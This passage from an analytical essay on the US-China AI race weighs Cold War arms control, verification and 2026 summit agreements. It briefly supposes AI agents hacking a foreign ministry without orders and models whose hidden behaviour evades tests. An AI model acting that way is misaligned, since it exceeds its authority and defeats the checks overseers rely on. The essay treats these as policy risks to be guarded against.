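| Separatist violence in Xinjiang, 1990s | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan |

Fravel argues that when the Chinese government was struggling to control Tibet or Xinjiang, it valued its neighbors' help more than distant mountains. A neighbor could help put down a revolt by closing its border, denying rebels shelter, or handing them over. China had claimed about 28,000 square kilometres of the Pamir mountains since the nineteenth century, but in 2002 it settled with Tajikistan for about 1,000. Kazakhstan received most of the land it disputed with China, and it sent suspected separatists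 back. Fravel calls the result a "diversionary peace", though China was still suppressing people at home.

The theory doesn't explain every case. Three compromises, including a 2004 deal with Russia over river islands, followed no threat at home. Fravel argues that China offered no compromises during the Cultural Revolution because its leaders had created the chaos deliberately. Offers of compromise also did not always prevent war. China's talks with India failed in 1960, and the two countries fought in October 1962, while China was still recovering from the famine.

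The kind of territory in dispute matters most for the AI race. China offered a compromise in all 16 disputes on its land frontier, in one of four over offshore islands, and in none of the three over what it considers its homeland (Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan). Fravel thinks few threats of any kind would be great enough to change its position on Taiwan. He also says its shelling of Taiwanese-held islands in 1958 is perhaps the only clear case in which radical politics at home made China belligerent in a territorial dispute. Taiwan's chip factories connect the AI race to the kind of dispute in which China has been least willing to compromise.

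The United States can't hand over rebels from Xinjiang, but it could offer lower tariffs or better chips, so a Chinese government worried about unemployment might have a reason to make a deal. Fravel (2023) says in *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War* that Chinese leaders have rarely, if ever, started a conflict purely as a diversion, partly because the state has so much control over opinion and protest. But he also worries that leaders who feel weak will overreact to challenges from outside. MIT Political Science quotes his warning that more pressure on China "could easily backfire". If he is right, tighter American chip controls would be more dangerous during a Chinese slowdown than during a boom.

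### Whether censorship removes voices for restraint

Censorship can silence people who want a more cautious foreign policy. In March 2022 Hu Wei, a scholar in Shanghai, published an essay urging Beijing to break with Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. The authorities soon blocked the website that carried it. Leaders who hear less criticism may also receive worse advice, although officials can disagree in private.

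But censors also silence people who want a tougher policy, and a government that can suppress public anger can back down more easily. When American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the Chinese government let angry students demonstrate outside American diplomatic buildings. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter jet collided in April 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, the government prevented protests and released the American crew after 11 days.

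People in China can call for caution on AI, and Chinese scientists discuss its dangers openly, even with foreign politicians. But criticism of the army's own AI programmes would be taboo. Censorship therefore gives Chinese leaders more freedom both to escalate and to compromise, and their choice depends on their goals.

### Agreement against a rival

Americans sometimes hold back their views even without a censor. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 to find out how concerns about careers and reputations affect debate on China. Participants held noticeably diverse views, but many perceived "groupthink" or "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure.

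Public debate in Washington may therefore look more united than its participants are. This could matter in a crisis, when a president has to choose quickly among the options advisers are willing to defend. But Cerny and Truex measured perceptions and attitudes, and did not test whether the pressure had changed any decision.

Americans who agree about China still argue about AI. Anthropic shared the Pentagon's concern about China and still fought the department over surveillance and weapons. The Senate let states keep enforcing their AI laws despite appeals to the race with China. If fear of China were enough to settle domestic disputes, it should have settled these two more easily than most.

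### Data centres in the 2026 midterms

Domestic disputes can also slow the race. In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won control of Congress, and candidates in many states promised to restrict the data centres that AI depends on. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported tighter rules and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Kanchwala's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that voters backed restrictions in almost every local ballot contest that analysts tracked. Groups that wanted faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026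 Midterms* (2026).

It is less clear that voters punished politicians for supporting AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on a scale from skeptic to booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. Interpreting this requires knowing how many of the winners were also boosters. If 80 percent of all House Republicans were, about 12 of the 15 losers would be expected to be boosters even if AI made no difference. ABC News also reports that data-centre regulation was not among the top issues for most voters.

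The campaign was also mostly about electricity bills and water. In a Gallup survey that Newsweek cites, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, but someone can oppose a local data centre and still want the United States to beat China. Newsweek also found that Republican and Democratic lawmakers held similar views on AI safety, on average. Voters who feared losing control of AI therefore had little reason to choose one party over the other because of that fear, so the result is weak evidence of how many such voters there were.

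Restrictions may delay projects or move them, perhaps to another state or country. President Trump can also stall federal limits. The American lead in computing power is so large that opponents would have to block a great deal of construction before China caught up in hardware. The lead in models is much smaller, so a modest delay might erase it.

A slower American programme would not necessarily make the race safer. Chinese voters can't elect governors who promise a moratorium, so this kind of electoral pressure would slow only the American side. In models of AI races, a leader that pauses can tempt a laggard to race, but a very hostile laggard may become more careful as it catches up. Which effect would be stronger between the United States and China is unknown.

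The weeks after the election also provide some evidence, though limited, against diversion. Trump's party lost Congress on 3 November, and within two weeks his administration tightened the chip controls, which could be read as a diversion. Three days later, however, Trump embraced Xi, which a president who needed a foreign enemy would have had little reason to do.

### When a new government changes course

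Elections settle disputes peacefully at home partly by letting the winners reverse what the losers did. The same freedom makes American promises to other countries less reliable. President Obama's government agreed in 2015 to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to those limits. An AI agreement that depended on a president's signature would face the same risk. This is the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe.

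Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect political changes in Washington, new chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improvement in relations with China. The trade truce expires about a week after the new Congress is due to convene. Congress could make it harder for Trump to trade chips for concessions. But Republicans' and Democrats' average positions on AI and national security are close, according to Newsweek, so the change of majority may matter less than the change in who wants Trump to succeed.

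A new government can undo its predecessor's hostile measures as well as its agreements. Trump, for example, undid Biden's worldwide limits on chip sales. China's leadership changes less often, because Xi has faced no term limit as president since 2018. But China's promises depend heavily on Xi, and outsiders know little about who will succeed him.

### Which half has better support

The evidence that both countries can contain AI disputes at home is stronger than the evidence that domestic calm makes them escalate abroad. Americans took their disputes to courts and polling stations in 2026, and the visible disputes in China went through arbitration and the courts. Containment has been incomplete, because a ruling about a military contract or a vote about data centres can change how a country competes. The evidence from China is also thinner, since the state controls much of what outsiders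 can see.

AI disputes between the two countries could still go beyond trade measures. The lack of any authority above the two governments is enough reason to expect that danger, even if neither leader had discontent at home to divert.

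## Agreements between states that keep different values

Two governments can limit their weapons while still detesting each other's systems. In May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow that limited nuclear missiles and the defenses against them. The Soviet Union remained a one-party communist state, and American forces were still fighting communists in Vietnam. Both men wanted to avoid a nuclear war, so they did not need to agree about property, religion or free speech.

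### Why Cold War arms control worked

By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being struck first, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty preserved this condition by limiting each country to two missile-defense sites, which a later protocol cut to one. Both governments chose to remain vulnerable because a country that felt safe behind its defenses might be tempted to strike first.

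Negotiators also kept the agreements narrow. Underground nuclear tests can look like small earthquakes, so in the early 1960s the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year in the Soviet Union to enforce a complete ban. The Soviet Union offered no more than three. The treaty of 1963 avoided the problem by banning only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the other's territory. Both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

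Limits on large objects were the easiest to verify. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and their 1972 agreements forbade interference with those satellites. Biological weapons were harder to detect because, from outside, a laboratory that makes them looks much like one that makes vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention, which also opened for signature in 1972, provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

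Values affected how much verification was possible. Soviet leaders refused intrusive inspections for decades and accepted them only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who was also opening up Soviet politics. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors verify the destruction. Gorbachev also needed to cut military spending, so his liberal views are only part of the explanation.

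Open societies have secrets to protect too. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to catch cheating often reveals weaknesses an enemy could exploit. An inspector who could confirm what an AI data centre was training might also learn how to copy the model or sabotage the site.

### How AI differs from missiles

The closest AI equivalent of the shared fear of nuclear war is the fear that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe by accident or in the hands of terrorists. Werbach (2025) draws this comparison in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* and sees frontier safety as an area where the two countries could cooperate. But nobody in the Cold War doubted that hydrogen bombs worked. Officials still disagree about whether AI could escape human control, and a government that doubts the danger has little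 reason to make concessions to avoid it.

An AI agreement is also hard to make narrow, because the skills that let a model repair software also help it find flaws to attack. By contrast, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere did not stop anyone from generating electricity. Werbach points out that many dangerous uses of AI, such as new cyberattacks and highly persuasive messages for recruiting spies, have military or intelligence value, so neither government is likely to give them up.

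Verifying an agreement on AI would be harder than verifying one on missiles, though not hopeless. Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's order. A 100-day run of that size would take about 29,000 H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022, running at 40 percent of their top speed. They would use about 40 megawatts of electricity, as much as about 30,000 American homes. The other country could probably find such a site from satellite images and power records, but couldn't tell from them whether the chips were training a banned model or answering customers' questions. As chips and training methods improve, a model of any given ability can also be trained at a smaller site. A country could also keep a secret copy of a banned model on a few hard drives, whereas it would need years to rebuild missiles it had destroyed.

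Unequal power between the two countries can also be an obstacle to agreement. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. It could object to a freeze on AI chips on similar grounds, since the United States has far more computing power. This obstacle would remain even if China became a democracy.

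### Four summits, two sets of texts

The United States and China have made several statements about AI since 2024, none of which is a treaty. Each government published its own account of their meetings, and the accounts do not always match.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
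| Beijing, May 2026 | "Strategic stability", based on fairness and reciprocity | "Strategic stability", without that condition |
| Washington, September 2026 | A Super Intelligence Dialogue and an incident channel | An AI Dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | AI should always remain under human control |

The Lima statement is the clearest of the four. The two governments issued separate summaries of the meeting that made the same point, although Werbach says that Biden and Xi Jinping "signed an agreement". The promise was easy to make because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. It doesn't cover AI that picks out targets or advises the person who makes the decision, and it gives neither country a way to check on the other.

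In May 2026, during Trump's visit to China, he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said this relationship would be based on "fairness and reciprocity", but the Congressional Research Service (2026) did not find those words in the Chinese accounts. Fox News reported that the American summary omitted Taiwan, which China's foreign ministry called the most important issue between the two countries. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce and gain time. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) were more hopeful and thought the meeting had helped make dialogue on AI more pragmatic.

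The September agreement went further. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and regular talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes the talks and the channel in nearly the same words. But the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference would become a problem in a binding agreement, because "super intelligence" could mean every chatbot or only a system that nobody has built yet.

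The Chinese text also says that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It now bases strategic stability on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The White House had added "fairness" and "reciprocity" in May. In Chinese diplomacy, "respect" usually includes respect for a country's political system, so the phrase is probably the closest these texts come to a promise that each side will leave the other's system alone.

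The terms of the November understanding are much harder to establish. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep the technology under human control, but presents this as his own view.

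Bessent's two phrases would also permit very different weapons. Requiring a person to take part in *any* military decision would bar a ship from firing its defenses automatically at incoming missiles, which some American systems can already do. If the rule covers only *major* actions, a drone could choose and kill its own targets, provided that a person had launched the wider operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding may prove important, but so far it consists of one official's description of a conversation.

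On the same day, the two presidents and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the declaration sets no timetable and that Putin said it would not force countries to comply.

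### Trump's objection to global rules

Trump and Xi publicly disagree about who should make rules for AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In July, Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards.

National interest explains fairly well why China's government, which stresses sovereignty, would want global rules. Common rules would restrain the leading country most, and China has many partners who might support its proposals. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai that month. Xi's phrase "human control" also leaves open which humans he means, so it could describe an AI that did whatever the Communist Party told it to.

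Trump's objection to global governance would allow a channel between two governments, but not a world body with inspectors. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote after the September summit that the United States is committed to dialogue, but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". However, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, says that in September Trump was also reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That reluctance could block a strict agreement even between two countries.

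### What an incident channel could do

The Cold War hotline shows how useful a simple communication channel can be. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader. The two governments set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link, the following year. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that he was sending planes to help the ship, not to join the fighting.

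An AI channel could carry similar messages. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry's computers without orders, Washington could warn Beijing before investigators there concluded that it was an attack. The channel would not require inspections, and neither side would have to slow its AI development.

But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. To be convincing, the warning would have to include evidence, such as records of the agents' instructions, which the company might not want to share with a foreign state. The US government might also not know about the incident until the company reported it. And a government that gives an early warning admits that it has lost control of something, which its rival could exploit.

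Few details of the channel are public. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

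The channel could also close when it is most needed. In August 2022, China suspended several military talks with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and the two countries did not agree to resume them until November 2023. For Beijing, refusing to talk is a way to show displeasure. A channel that either government can close as a punishment gives much less protection than one that both promise to keep open in a crisis.

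### A guarantee of autonomy

Neither the dialogue nor the channel addresses the fear that the winner of an AI race will impose its own system on the loser. The researchers who ran *Intelligence Rising* proposed an agreement to address it. Each government would promise that if it led in AI, it would respect the other's autonomy and form of government. Losing the race would then be much less frightening, so the side that was behind would have less reason to attack or cut corners.

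Nixon and Brezhnev made a comparable promise in 1972. Alongside that year's missile agreements, they signed a declaration that ideological differences were no obstacle to normal relations based on sovereignty and non-interference. The declaration had little effect on how the two governments behaved in other countries. Within 18 months, the United States had put its forces on nuclear alert because it thought Soviet troops might enter a war in the Middle East.

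Two other cases help show when such promises hold. In 1962, President Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. American presidents kept that pledge for the rest of the Cold War, although they detested Cuba's government and could easily have defeated its army. But Cuba still had a powerful ally, and the CIA kept trying to undermine its government covertly. In 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, but Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. The Cuban case suggests that a state can keep a guarantee despite deep hostility if the weaker side retains some protection, and that it is easier to keep a promise not to invade than one not to interfere at all.

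A country that had gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI would be in a stronger position than the United States was in 1962 or Russia was in 2014. Nobody could punish it for breaking its word, which is the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. A formal treaty would help only a little, because governments can withdraw from treaties. American presidents withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

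The promise would also be hard to define. Both governments can recognize an invasion, but they disagree about what counts as interference. If an American chatbot told Chinese users what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, many Americans would call it free speech, while Beijing might call it subversion. The difference in values would therefore lead to a dispute over whether someone had broken the agreement. Taiwan is an even harder case, because Beijing would want any guarantee of China's autonomy to cover the island, but the people of Taiwan elect their own government. In Shenzhen, Xi again asked the United States to "do the right thing" about Taiwan, and Trump said that the United States does not support the island's independence.

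### What verification would require

The greater the prize for cheating, the better the inspections have to be. Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth 1 to a government, cheating successfully is worth *V*, and cheating and getting caught is worth 0. If *d* is the chance of getting caught, cheating pays when

(1 − *d*) × *V* > 1.

To deter cheating, inspectors must therefore catch at least a share 1 − 1/*V* of violations.

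| Value of successful cheating (*V*) | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

A government might gain only a little by cheating on a small limit, so mediocre inspections would be enough. Inspections would have to be nearly perfect if a government thought that cheating would bring it lasting control over its rival.

The calculation also assumes that a violation is detected before it gives a country a decisive advantage, since after that being caught would do the country no harm. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the steps toward that advantage. They would need to trace advanced chips from the few factories that make them, so that neither government could fill a secret data centre. They would also need to know what the declared chips were computing, perhaps by recording samples of the work and rerunning them on a computer that both sides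 trusted.

A guarantee of autonomy would also require the hardest check. Inspectors would have to establish that the leading AI would refuse an order to overthrow or coerce the other government, and that the model they tested was the one in use. The House committee chairmen who investigated Chinese models warned that ordinary tests can miss hidden behavior, and Chinese inspectors would have the same reason to doubt an American model.

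Another way to make the promise credible is to leave the weaker country able to retaliate. The two governments could agree not to use AI to find each other's missile submarines, disrupt each other's nuclear command systems or build a shield against a full attack. The promise would then depend less on goodwill. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty followed the same logic, but current American policy conflicts with that logic, since in 2025 Trump announced plans for a national missile defense called Golden Dome. It would also be very difficult to verify that neither country was secretly tracking the other's submarines.

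### Narrow deals or pressure for liberal norms

Narrow safety deals have the best record and require the least trust. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Both countries would benefit if this stopped a terrorist from making a biological weapon, whatever they thought of each other's political systems. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no breakthrough in the September summit but thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

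Critics can reply that such deals do not slow the race. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Narrow deals could even do harm if they persuaded the public that the danger was under control. But an incident channel that prevented one accidental war would be worth having even if the race did not slow.

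Others want the United States to press China to accept liberal norms, for example by refusing to sell it surveillance equipment or tying trade to human rights. The best argument for this is that it addresses the cause of the distrust. Haas found that Reagan's fear of the Soviet Union faded as Gorbachev liberalized it. Democracies also rarely fight each other. If China protected dissent, Americans would have less reason to fear its success, and Chinese people would be freer.

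Pressure can also confirm a rival's fears. In Document No. 9 the Party treated constitutional democracy as a threat to its rule, so the more openly Washington demanded political change, the more Chinese leaders would expect an American victory to end their rule. Outside pressure on the Soviet Union had mixed results. At the end of 1974, Congress passed a law that made normal trade with communist countries depend on whether they let their people emigrate. Moscow cancelled a trade agreement in protest, and the number of Jews it let leave fell from about 21,000 in 1974 to 13,000 in 1975. The number rose to 51,000 in 1979, when the law was still in force but relations were better and the two countries were completing another missile agreement.

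The United States also has less leverage over China's AI than it once had, because Chinese models are close to the frontier. It may have less moral authority too. Werbach notes that American immigration officers are pushing to use facial recognition and generative AI more widely, and suggests that the two governments might find common ground in resisting limits on how states use such tools. Cooperation based on that shared value could harm people in both countries.

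### Whether a guarantee abandons people

The most serious moral objection to a guarantee of autonomy is that it protects governments but not the people they rule. A promise to respect China's form of government would be a promise not to help Uyghurs or dissidents overthrow it. AI could make this worse. If AI police and censors could keep a government in power indefinitely, one of the few remaining threats to it would come from abroad, and the guarantee would remove that threat. Two countries could both avoid foreign domination and still each end up with a government that its own people could never replace.

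Governments with very different political systems also find it easy to agree on protecting themselves. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in November says that the consent of states and the immunity of their officials are "of paramount importance", and that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. The court had issued a warrant for Putin's arrest in 2023 over the removal of children from Ukraine.

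Defenders of a guarantee can reasonably reply that dissidents would lose little if the United States gave up the option of force. The United States is not going to liberate Xinjiang by war, and should not, since China has nuclear weapons and a nuclear war would kill many of the people the liberators wanted to help. The guarantee would also bind China, protecting American voters from a Chinese government with far better AI.

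A guarantee that forbids peaceful support is harder to defend. The 1975 Helsinki agreement offers a possible compromise. Thirty-five countries signed it, including the United States and the Soviet Union. It accepted Europe's borders and promised non-interference, which Moscow wanted, but it also committed every government to respect human rights. Many critics called it a surrender of Eastern Europe. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague then used the text to press their governments to keep their promises. The police arrested many of them, but their groups attracted attention and support abroad.

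A similar AI agreement could rule out invasion, sabotage and secret efforts to overthrow a government, while leaving each country free to criticize the other, publish uncensored information and take in refugees. These freedoms make it easier to defend than a promise of complete non-interference, which would abandon far more people. But they would probably also make it less reassuring to Chinese leaders, many of whom blame Western ideas for the Soviet collapse.
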